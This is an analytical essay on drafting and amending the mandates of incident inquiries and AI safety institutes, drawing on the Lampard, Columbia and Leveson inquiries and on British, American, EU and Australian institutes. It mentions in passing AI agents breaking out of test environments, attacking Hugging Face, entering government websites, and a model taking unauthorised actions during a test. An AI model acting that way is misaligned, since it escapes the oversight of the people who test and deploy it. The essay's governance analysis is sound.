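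In her statement on the final terms, Lampard explained why she had accepted or refused the main changes. She moved the end date from 2020 to 2023 because serious failings had continued, and let the inquiry consider cases where patients had suffered serious harm but survived. She refused to add deaths among patients treated in the community, one of the most common requests, because it would have taken the inquiry well beyond its original purpose and delayed a report that might prevent further deaths. Hodge Jones & Allen's *HJA Respond To Terms Of Reference For The Lampard Inquiry Announcement* records that the firm's 119 clients had wanted more comprehensive terms, but Lampard's statement at least gave them reasons they could argue with.

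Lampard also refused to examine how well outside bodies such as the Care Quality Commission had done their jobs, and looked only at how the trusts responded to them. This looks a lot like the limit on Robert Francis's first inquiry into Stafford Hospital, but her terms give her more freedom than his did. Clause 6 of the UK government's *Terms of reference for the Lampard Inquiry* lets her investigate any issue she considers "relevant and important" to understanding inpatient care, and an explanatory note outside the terms indicates how she is inclined to interpret them. She can therefore adjust her interpretation without waiting for another minister, though a clause this broad could also let an inquiry grow without anyone's approval.

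Both inquiries lost time because they had started without legal powers. This is some evidence against starting that way to save time, although the comparison leaves out inquiries that managed well without powers and so never needed converting. Ireton, citing the National Audit Office, argues that an inquiry's cost and length depend more on its subject, scope and approach than on its legal status. An AI commissioner who prefers a voluntary investigation could write into the terms that if key witnesses have not agreed to attend within, say, six weeks, the commissioner must grant legal powers or explain publicly why not.

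### The Columbia board and its charter

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had an investigation board in place within two hours, under a plan it had adopted after the Challenger disaster of 1986. The drawback of starting so quickly was that the board was investigating NASA under a charter NASA had written.

Bart Gordon, a Democratic congressman, listed the remaining problems with the Columbia board's terms in a letter of 7 February, a day after NASA had made a first round of changes. SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003) reproduces the letter. The board still had to follow "applicable NASA policies and procedures" and schedule its work and reports "in coordination with the NASA Administrator". It had only 60 days, and a team approved by the administrator, with members drawn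 from NASA, would draft the final report.

The board's chair, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, and its members also wanted changes, and they proposed a new charter in their first week, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003). They asked for their own staff, budget and records, and for the chair to be able to appoint new members. At a congressional hearing on 12 February, Sherwood Boehlert, chair of the House Science Committee, accepted that NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had sincerely promised independence. But he wanted the charter's words "to match everyone's intent" (SpaceNews). O'Keefe announced a second amendment that day and signed the final version on 18 February.

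SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003) contains the new text, under which the board followed "policies and procedures adopted by the Board". It could schedule its work, use outside support and publish reports "as the Board deems appropriate". Fox News' *Rules governing Columbia investigative board changed to reflect independence from NASA* reports that the revision also removed the 60-day limit. The revision was complete 17 days after the accident, and the board kept working throughout.

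The wording alone was reason enough to act, without evidence that NASA was interfering. Gordon even praised the agency's openness. The wording was also much easier to change in February than it would have been after a dispute over the findings. A week after O'Keefe signed the charter, Gehman wrote to him asking that he reassign senior shuttle managers who had been involved in preparing the flight. Gehman might have found that letter harder to write if he had needed NASA's approval for his timetable.

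The amendments freed the board from NASA more than they widened its subject. Its charter already asked for root causes, and the board chose to read that broadly. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the board broadened its mandate at the outset because it suspected that the accident had roots in NASA's history and culture. An appendix attributes the broader mandate more to congressional committees, which had asked for a broad review of the whole shuttle programme. The board's suspicion and the committees' request probably both mattered.

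The physical cause was a piece of foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. But the board concluded that management practices were "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam, according to Spaceflight Now. It could hardly have supported that conclusion in 60 days, and the investigation took nearly seven months. The new charter also let the board add people suited to the work. The space policy scholar John Logsdon and the former astronaut Sally Ride, two of the three members of the group that studied NASA's history, budget and culture, joined in March.

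In February 2003, NASA was in much the same position as an AI company that commissions an investigation into itself, except that Congress funded NASA and could put pressure on it. An AI company's investigators usually have no such ally, so they need to get the wording of the mandate right before they sign.

### The cancelled second part of the Leveson inquiry

The Leveson inquiry into the British press had two parts from the start. The first covered the culture and ethics of newspapers. The second was to examine unlawful conduct at particular newspaper companies and how the police had dealt with it, but it could not start until criminal cases were over. On 1 March 2018, before the second part had begun, Hancock and Rudd used section 14 to end the inquiry (*DCMS and Home Office Correspondence with Sir Brian Leveson*, 2018).

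Ministers sought this change, but the chair, Sir Brian Leveson, opposed it. Inforrm's *Government Abandons Leveson Part Two* (2018) reports that he "fundamentally disagreed" and had written to the government in January to answer its arguments. In it, he urged ministers to start the second part "as soon as possible", according to iMediaEthics' *No Leveson Two inquiry, UK Culture Secretary says Press Inquiry 'Formally Closing'*.

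Matt Hancock, the culture secretary, justified the cancellation to MPs by saying that he wanted to concentrate on the press's current problems, and that reopening a costly and slow inquiry was the wrong way to do so. Press Gazette's *Government closes Leveson Inquiry and pledges to repeal Section 40 laws* reports his claim that two-thirds of people who responded directly to a consultation opposed reopening it, against 12% in favour. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, so these figures may not reflect wider opinion. They also don't show whether the inquiry's first part had answered the second part's questions. The Conservatives had signalled the cancellation in their election manifesto the year before, as The Independent noted, so the consultation probably didn't prompt the decision.

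Hancock told MPs that Leveson agreed the inquiry should not continue on its existing terms, but wanted it to continue "in an amended form". Ministers could therefore have used section 5 to narrow the second part to the questions that still mattered. They ended the inquiry instead, which saved several years of work and expense but left no inquiry to answer the questions about police and newspaper conduct.

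This case weakens the advice to keep a first inquiry narrow and promise a second stage in its terms. The promise is still useful because the government would have to break it publicly, but it may do so after a change of ministers or a long wait. An AI commissioner could reduce that risk by appointing the second team and setting aside its budget before the first team reports.

### Making it harder to narrow the terms

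The power that let British ministers widen the Post Office inquiry would also have let them narrow it. Ministers seem to have used it with restraint. Ireton told the Statutory Inquiries Committee in February 2024 that nobody had interfered with inquiries in the way critics of the Act had feared, although the cancellation of Leveson's second part arguably comes close. Nathan Critch of the University of Birmingham told the same session that even the perception of a risk damages an inquiry's legitimacy.

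| Rule | Effect on widening | Effect on narrowing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commissioner consults the chair (current British law) | Quick | Equally quick | The commissioner can ignore the chair's answer. |
| The commissioner publishes reasons | Little delay | The commissioner must defend the change in public | It works only if someone is paying attention. |
| The chair must consent | The chair can refuse more work | The chair can block it | A chair could protect an inquiry that has grown too large. |
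| Both parties must consent (a typical contract) | The company can block it | The investigators can block it | Terms that start narrow tend to stay narrow. |
| The legislature must approve | Slow | Slow and public | A government with a majority will usually win. |

The opposition proposed requiring the chair's consent when Parliament debated the Act in 2005, according to TheyWorkForYou. A House of Lords committee recommended the same requirement in 2014, for both setting and amending the terms (Local Government Lawyer). The government still had not agreed in 2025, when it rejected the committee's recommendations that needed a new act, according to the law firm TLT.

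A consent rule would be easy to get around on its own. A minister who couldn't remove a question could still end the whole inquiry under section 14, cut its budget, or keep the chair waiting for an answer, as happened to Lampard. A rule against narrowing should therefore cover all three.

The mandate also shouldn't make it impossible to narrow an inquiry, because some are too large. It makes more sense to treat widening and narrowing differently. Widening could require only a reasoned request and the money to pay for it, while narrowing would require the investigators' consent or, if they refused, approval from someone with no stake in the result. In a government inquiry, a parliamentary committee could make that decision. A company and its investigators could name a retired judge in their agreement to make it.

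### A clause for changing the terms

The following wording is for an AI incident investigation. The commissioner may be a government or a company.

1. The investigators may ask the commissioner to amend these terms at any time. Anyone the incident has affected may ask the investigators to make a request.
2. Grounds for a request include evidence of a cause outside the terms, a refusal to provide evidence, a relevant court judgment, and a similar incident that may share a cause.
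3. The request must give the new wording, the evidence for it, and the extra time, money and powers it would need.
4. The commissioner must consult the people affected and any organisation that the change would bring into scope, and must publish a decision with reasons within 14 days. If the commissioner does not decide in time, the change takes effect.
5. The investigators continue with the existing questions in the meantime. Everyone who holds evidence relevant to the request must preserve it.
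6. Evidence already taken remains usable, with whatever protection the investigators promised when they took it. Witnesses may add to their evidence before the investigators use it to answer a new question.
7. The commissioner may remove a question, cut the budget, or suspend or end the investigation only if the investigators agree in writing or the named independent person approves. The commissioner must publish the reasons and state who, if anyone, will take over the unanswered questions.
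8. After each change, the commissioner must publish the full terms with the date and the alterations marked.

Fourteen days is short, but O'Keefe amended the Columbia charter on the day of the hearing. The sixth paragraph matters most when an investigation gains legal powers. If an engineer spoke in confidence to a voluntary investigation, her words shouldn't become public when the investigation gains those powers. She may also have left out what her manager told her, because nobody was asking about management then. The last paragraph deals with a smaller problem. The Columbia charter that SpaceRef posted on 18 February still had "Revised: February 6, 2003" at the foot, which could easily have confused anyone checking which version applied.

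Companies will probably resist the fourth paragraph, which would treat their silence as agreement. Investigators could instead negotiate specific extensions in advance, while the company still wants their signature. The agreement on the Hugging Face breach could have provided that any sign of a cause in training would add one question about training and three weeks to answer it. A researcher's remark that the agents had been trained to collaborate would then have triggered the extension. The two extra visits that OpenAI granted only gave the investigators more data on the same seven questions.

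## Writing the charter of an AI safety institute

The terms of reference for an incident investigation lapse once the investigators have answered them. An AI safety institute never delivers a final report, so its staff may still be applying its charter ten years later to systems that nobody had imagined when ministers approved it. The drafter also has no accident to start from, and so can't count back from a date of failure or check the wording against a chain of causes.

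Independence is also harder to protect. METR could finish its work at OpenAI and leave, but an institute has to return to the same few companies whenever they train a new model, so it always has some reason not to offend them. And because the work has no end, nobody can judge an institute by whether it has answered its questions, so the charter needs to provide some other test.

### Four founding texts

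The British government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out the institute's mandate. Its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would start by testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. It would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

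The American centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six functions. The centre writes guidelines and helps industry with voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national-security risks. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for back doors in the adversaries' systems, and coordinates testing with defence and intelligence agencies. Finally, it represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last function can conflict with the testing, because a foreign regulator could use a finding that an American model is dangerous to justify regulating it.

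The EU's AI Office has two founding texts. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created it inside an existing directorate-general of the European Commission, so that officials could start preparing before the AI Act became law. The Office's powers come from the Act, which makes the Commission the sole enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models and lets it demand documents, test a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as passed, these powers began in August 2026. The decision also gives the Office the job of supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, so the same officials both promote and regulate the industry.

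Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its three goals are to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators and agencies, and to shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, Information Age reported that it would also ensure AI companies complied with Australian law, but none of the three goals includes ensuring compliance. In a brief on setting up the institute, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) expected in-house testing of frontier models to start by 30 April 2026, later than the institute's simpler functions. A separate Office of AI, created in July 2026, will design and legislate a national AI standard (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*).

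| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Policy paper | Decision of the commerce secretary | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Government announcement under a national plan |
| Host | Founded in the science department, which merged with the business department in July 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology | Industry department |
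| Main functions | Testing, research, sharing information | Testing, voluntary standards, assessing foreign systems, resisting foreign regulation | Testing, monitoring, investigating infringements, supporting adoption | Testing, advising regulators, international work |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Documents, testing, restrictions and fines, through the Commission | None |
| Who can change the mandate | Ministers | The commerce secretary | The Commission for the decision, EU lawmakers for the Act | The government |

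Only the European office has legal powers over developers, and only its mandate rests partly on legislation. A new commissioner in Brussels could reorganize the Office but could not drop the duties the Act gives it.

### Administrative decision or statute

Officials can set up an institute quickly by administrative decision. The Commission's decision took effect four weeks after it was made. Legislation takes far longer and may never pass. In September 2024 the British government was drafting a bill to turn its institute into an arm's-length body, according to *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. ControlAI, a campaign group, notes that ministers also promised a statutory body in their January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety. If ministers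 had waited for an act before hiring anyone, they would have had no institute when agents started breaking out of their test environments.

The main argument for a statute is that ministers can redirect an institute they created without one. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the British institute to have operational freedom and limited political control, and cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a cautionary example. The government had intended to make that centre independent but never did, which the Tony Blair Institute believed made it less effective.

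Being close to ministers also has advantages. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). An alarming test result can therefore reach the top of government within hours. But when the institute keeps quiet about a result, the public may find it hard to tell whether it did so because the evidence was weak or because the result was inconvenient.

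Members of Congress have tried to give the American centre a firmer basis. The US House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would establish a centre in law. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring such legislation, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A statute would not guarantee the money, because Congress decides on spending separately. It also would not fully protect the people in charge, as the dismissal of the NTSB's vice chair showed.

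Statutes can also go out of date. The Tony Blair Institute proposed leaving thresholds, evaluation metrics, reporting formats and the details of model access out of the act and letting competent authorities set them. This seems right. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, for instance, would be a poor way to define which models an institute may study, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. An act could be short if it covered only the institute's purpose, who appoints and dismisses its head, its access to models, and its right to publish.

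A drafter who can't wait for legislation could still copy the EU, which issued a decision first and passed a law soon afterwards. That worked partly because the EU's legislators had already reached a political agreement on the AI Act. Without a similar agreement, a promise of a later statute is weak, so the drafter should put as many protections as possible into the first document.

### A general duty or a list of risks

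Britain's duty to "minimise surprise" is general enough to cover technology that doesn't exist yet. The 2023 paper added four areas for early testing, which were expected to expand: misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators. When Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests in 2026, the institute did not need a new mandate to study what had happened.

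Under the American text, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't listed. The words "such as" leave room to add it, and after the events of 2026 nobody could sensibly deny that it is a demonstrable risk. But a few years ago, an official who wanted to stop work on loss of control could sensibly have argued that it wasn't demonstrable. An institute meant to give early warning needs to be able to study dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet.

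A charter that lists the institute's tasks does have advantages, because staff know what they should be doing and the director can refuse a minister's pet project. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year for work that ranges from cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to AI's influence on people's opinions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn against overstretching those staff. They also want the institute to help build a British industry of AI testing firms and to support government procurement, though they accept that this would need a political decision to widen its mandate. Both suggestions are reasonable, and a general mandate usually grows through reasonable additions like these.

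The two approaches can be combined in a charter that states a general purpose, with the institute publishing a short list of priorities each year and giving reasons for any change. The drafter can check a draft list by asking whether the institute could have worked on each of the previous year's incidents. In 2026 these would include the attack on Hugging Face, the visa forms and the false murder tip. Excluding an incident may be fine, but it should be deliberate.

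A general duty also makes failure hard to spot. If the institute's purpose is to reduce surprise, its charter could require it to publish dated forecasts of what models will be able to do in the next twelve months, and later report how far off they were. Some forecasts, such as those about weapons, would have to stay secret. Even so, a legislature would have better evidence of the institute's performance than a list of papers published and models tested.

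### Research body or regulator

The Tony Blair Institute argued that Britain's institute should have a basis in law but should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as "a trusted, independent technical body". It compared the institute to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which companies consult because these bodies have expertise and can't punish anyone. The argument resembles the one for protecting witnesses in a safety investigation. An engineer may show a strange result to a researcher at the institute, but she will probably consult a lawyer first if the institute can fine her employer.

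The paper's model for a legally independent adviser was the National Data Guardian, which gives guidance on health data while a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the enforcement powers.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise. But it points out that the institute "is not a regulator", and that companies that cooperate voluntarily may withhold a new model from the institute until its release, fail to disclose an incident, or carry on as before when the institute disagrees with them about safety.

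The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework, including missing definitions of acceptable risk, no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. It also found weak protection for whistleblowers. Its remedies include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

Suppose the institute finds that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, but the developer disagrees and plans to release it within days. Under the 2023 paper, the institute can warn the company and tell ministers, but it can't delay the release. The seventh gap the committee identifies is that the country has no power to delay one.

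The two documents conflict less than they first appear to, because both are compatible with having an institute do the testing and another authority make the decisions. The Tony Blair Institute was mostly concerned with who should have regulatory powers, and accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. The committee complains that these powers are missing altogether. It wants the AI safety institute's voluntary cooperation "protected and strengthened", and thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable.

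They differ more on urgency. The 2024 paper described the cyber, biological and national-security risks of then-current frontier systems as limited, and concluded that those risks did not yet justify restrictive regulation. That assessment was fair at the time, but it would be hard to defend after agents had attacked Hugging Face and entered Australian government websites.

ControlAI would make the institute the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards. The best argument for this is that few people understand these systems, so a separate regulator would have to compete with the institute for staff or take its word on technical questions. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave the example of early factory laws, which had little effect because the government was not equipped to enforce them. Its answer, in 1833, was an inspectorate of just four people (Narayan, 2026, *Building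 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Narayan was arguing for expert institutions, though the factory inspectors had powers that today's institute lacks. Parliament's human rights committee also wants more than advice, and in September it called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

Nobody yet has good evidence on whether regulatory power would make developers less open with their testers. The EU will be the first real test, but its enforcement powers are only months old. For now, it seems safer to leave penalties to a separate regulator that can draw on the institute's findings. Developers may still be less open, because they will know where the findings could go. The charter should therefore say which results the institute must pass on, such as any evidence that a model could help cause mass casualties,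 and keep ordinary technical conversations confidential. It should also require a named minister to reply in writing when the institute warns against a release.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Companies voluntarily give Britain's institute early access to models. In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners saw them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration later dropped the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is long enough for a developer to release a model.

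A British law might not have helped much. Both companies are American, and a British order to hand over a model would have caught them between two governments. Britain could refuse to let a company sell an untested model in the country, but the company might just launch there later. The EU can make that threat more credibly because it is a much larger market.

There is also a good case for keeping some access voluntary. The AI Security Institute says its close collaborations with companies give it privileged access to how they develop their models and let it support their safety decisions. A legal duty could force a company to hand over a model, but it probably couldn't make the people who trained it speak frankly. The law should therefore set a minimum and leave anything beyond it to agreement. The minimum might be a set number of days with the model, enough computing power to test it properly,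 and a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

The right to test a new model would work better if it started when a developer first let the model act on its own inside the company, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Most discussion of access concerns tests before release, which would have come too late for the main model in the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased research prototype. The Commons committee treats internal use, training and containment as a separate gap. Starting earlier would give testers much more to do, so the clause would have to be limited to a developer's most capable models.

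In October the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Ministers would presumably need the institute's experts to do some of that testing. If the same researcher visits a company sometimes by invitation and sometimes under a legal order, the company may start treating her as an inspector on every visit, which would revive the Tony Blair Institute's worry about trust. The charter could address this by assigning compulsory tests to a different team.

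Where access stays voluntary, the public should at least be able to read the terms. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the developers had agreed to, or whether any had stopped complying.

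### Should the institute investigate incidents?

A national institute seems the obvious body to investigate an AI incident, because it has people who can read agents' transcripts and may already have a working copy of the model, which METR and Redwood lacked at OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the British institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that the government would look at how to identify and report near misses. NIST lists guidance from the American centre on incident readiness and response. But finding the causes of an incident is a different job from responding to it, and neither the British institute nor the American centre has that job among the functions in its founding text or current mandate.

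An institute may struggle to investigate the failure of a model it tested. Suppose it examines a model in March and reports nothing alarming, and in June the model's agents shut down a hospital's computers. Investigators would have to ask why the March tests missed the problem. If the institute led the investigation, its staff would be judging their colleagues' work. Even if they were honest, they might miss the answer because they share the assumptions behind the tests.

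The institute's limited role helps a little, because it did not approve the model and so has less to defend than a regulator that had. But it may have advised the company on safeguards. It also depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model, at least while access is voluntary, and it could lose that goodwill by writing a harsh report.

The Claude Mythos 5 incident is an even clearer example. The two possible investigators were Anthropic, which had built the model, and the British institute, which had built the test. An outsider would have been better placed than either to judge how much each had contributed to the incident.

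Aviation dealt with this conflict by separating accident investigators from regulators. The NTSB began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in a 1974 law because it might have to criticise the department. Annex 13 now requires accident investigators to be independent of the aviation authorities. This independence proved valuable after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a model the Federal Aviation Administration had certified, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had made unrealistic assumptions about how pilots would respond to many alerts at once, and recommended that the regulator change how it checked such assumptions. The regulator would have found it much harder to reach that conclusion about its own process.

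A separate AI investigator would need expensive specialists who might have little to do between serious incidents, and it would recruit from the same small group of people as the institute, the companies and METR. Saving money was part of the case for moving England's health investigators into the hospital regulator. The EU has no separate investigator for frontier models. Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office, which also supervises the developers.

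The NTSB makes up for its shortage of experts by letting the manufacturer, the airline and others with technical knowledge take part in an investigation as "parties". The Federal Aviation Administration is always included. The parties help gather facts, but the Board alone writes the analysis and decides on the probable cause. An AI investigator could work the same way with a permanent staff of perhaps a dozen people, who would study near misses when there was no major incident. The institute would lend it engineers who had not worked on the model's tests, while engineers who had worked on them would give evidence as witnesses.

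Until such a body exists, a government could ask another country's institute to lead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Several of them run joint exercises, so the drafter would have to check that the chosen institute had not helped test the same model. The visiting team might also need the developer's permission to see confidential material.

The national institute will hold some of the most useful evidence, whoever leads the investigation. Its charter should require it to preserve its test records and give them to the investigators in full, including any odd behaviour that staff noticed but left out of their report.

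## Changing a safety institute's mandate

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and the international network of these institutes removed it from its own name. None of these changes required a new law. The institutes' functions, which determine which dangers they look for, also changed, by different amounts, but received less attention than the names.

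### The British institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", yet Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

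The institute's founding documents cast doubt on that promise. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said in 2023 that the institute would research risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The policy paper that followed listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the effects on society that the institute would probably test for first. Freedom of speech was not one of its testing priorities, so Kyle was partly excluding something the institute had never planned to test.

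Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This seems roughly true of the institute's published tests, though its mandate supports the claim less well. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives headline results from its April 2024 tests, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias.

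In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a fund called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and he still allowed that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, but cited no survey or consultation.

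Much of the AI Security Institute's earlier work on society continued under other headings. The institute now lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias and discrimination have no separate heading. The institute set up its societal resilience team in response to problems such as chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when a user asks.

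### The American centre and the international network

The US AI Safety Institute had focused on understanding and defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would continue the voluntary testing and also assess foreign AI systems, track international competition and oppose foreign regulation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security".

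The centre's publications changed too, at least in emphasis. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 the renamed centre published an evaluation comparing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones, as its new functions called for.

The international network began in November 2024 with ten members. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, and its priorities included safety research and good practice in testing. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes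 the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator, and the ten members stayed.

| | British institute | American centre | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old functions | Testing, safety research and sharing information, with effects on society among four testing areas | Defining risks, testing models and advising on how to reduce risks | Safety research, good practice in testing, and common ways to interpret results |
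| New functions | Testing and research on serious risks with security implications | Testing for "demonstrable" risks, voluntary standards, and assessing foreign systems | The science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
| Dropped | Bias | No named risk, though loss of control is not among the examples | Safety research as a headline aim |
| Added | Criminal misuse, and a leading role in testing models from any country | International competition, and opposing foreign regulation | A coordinator |
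| Who decided | The technology secretary | The commerce secretary, under the president's direction | The members |
| Consultation | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned beyond the members |
| Did the work change? | A little | Yes, in emphasis | Probably a little |

The network's later work has been technical. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests of AI. But its members have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, while Britain's AI minister had talked about public trust. Governments that disagree about what safety requires can still agree on how to run a test, which may be the best argument for the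 network's more technical name.

### Further changes in 2026

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the British science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records. The Institute for Government thought the old department had "made sense". The institute's functions stayed the same, but the Cabinet Office also leads efforts to get the civil service to use AI. The institute may therefore end up testing a model that its own department wants to buy.

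The institute's official mission has also changed. In 2023 it was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The AI Security Institute's stated aims on its government page are now "to equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing them. The new wording gives more weight to remedies, but it names governments as the beneficiaries and leaves out humanity, which could matter if a government preferred not to publish a finding.

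The institute received more tasks in the autumn, beginning with the work on how to respond to agent incidents. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million of new money, which also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share.

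In the United States, NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations it works with, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It kept some of the group's earlier work but changed the group's scope, as FedScoop reported. By the end of September, NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, and the centre later appeared under a third name that also included those words. These last changes were to wording, and the six functions stayed much the same.

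The White House's task force on AI could affect the centre more. It gave the job of designing incident reporting to a Pentagon official, not to the centre. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, it may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The centre could then keep its function of helping industry to develop voluntary standards but have little left to do under it, which a drafter watching only the centre's mandate would miss.

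### Focus or removal

The British and American changes can each be read in two ways. On the favourable reading, governments focused a loose remit on the most severe risks. A small body can't test for everything, and Britain already has equality and data protection regulators that deal with discrimination. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* takes a similar view of the American change, describing the institute's "core mission" as continuing under a new name.

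The other reading is that ministers removed subjects that had become unwelcome. Kyle's announcement came days after the American vice president, JD Vance, had warned a summit in Paris against being too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle's remarks struck "a very similar note". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described the government as turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Carvao (2025) wrote that the American announcement moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

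Several kinds of evidence could help decide between them, including what happened to the dropped subject. If a government only wants its institute to specialise, it should make sure somebody else does the remaining work. Kyle named other programmes for bias, which counts in his favour. But their department was broken up 17 months later, and the fact sheet on the break-up does not list who took over the work on bias.

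Another question is whether the government applied its own test consistently. If it dropped bias from the institute's mandate because the harm was not severe enough, it should have dropped other moderate harms too, but it added fraud. An automated system that wrongly refused benefits to 100,000 disabled people could easily do more harm than most frauds. Ministers could answer that fraud is a crime and the institute's new partners are the police and security services, but that is a different reason from severity.

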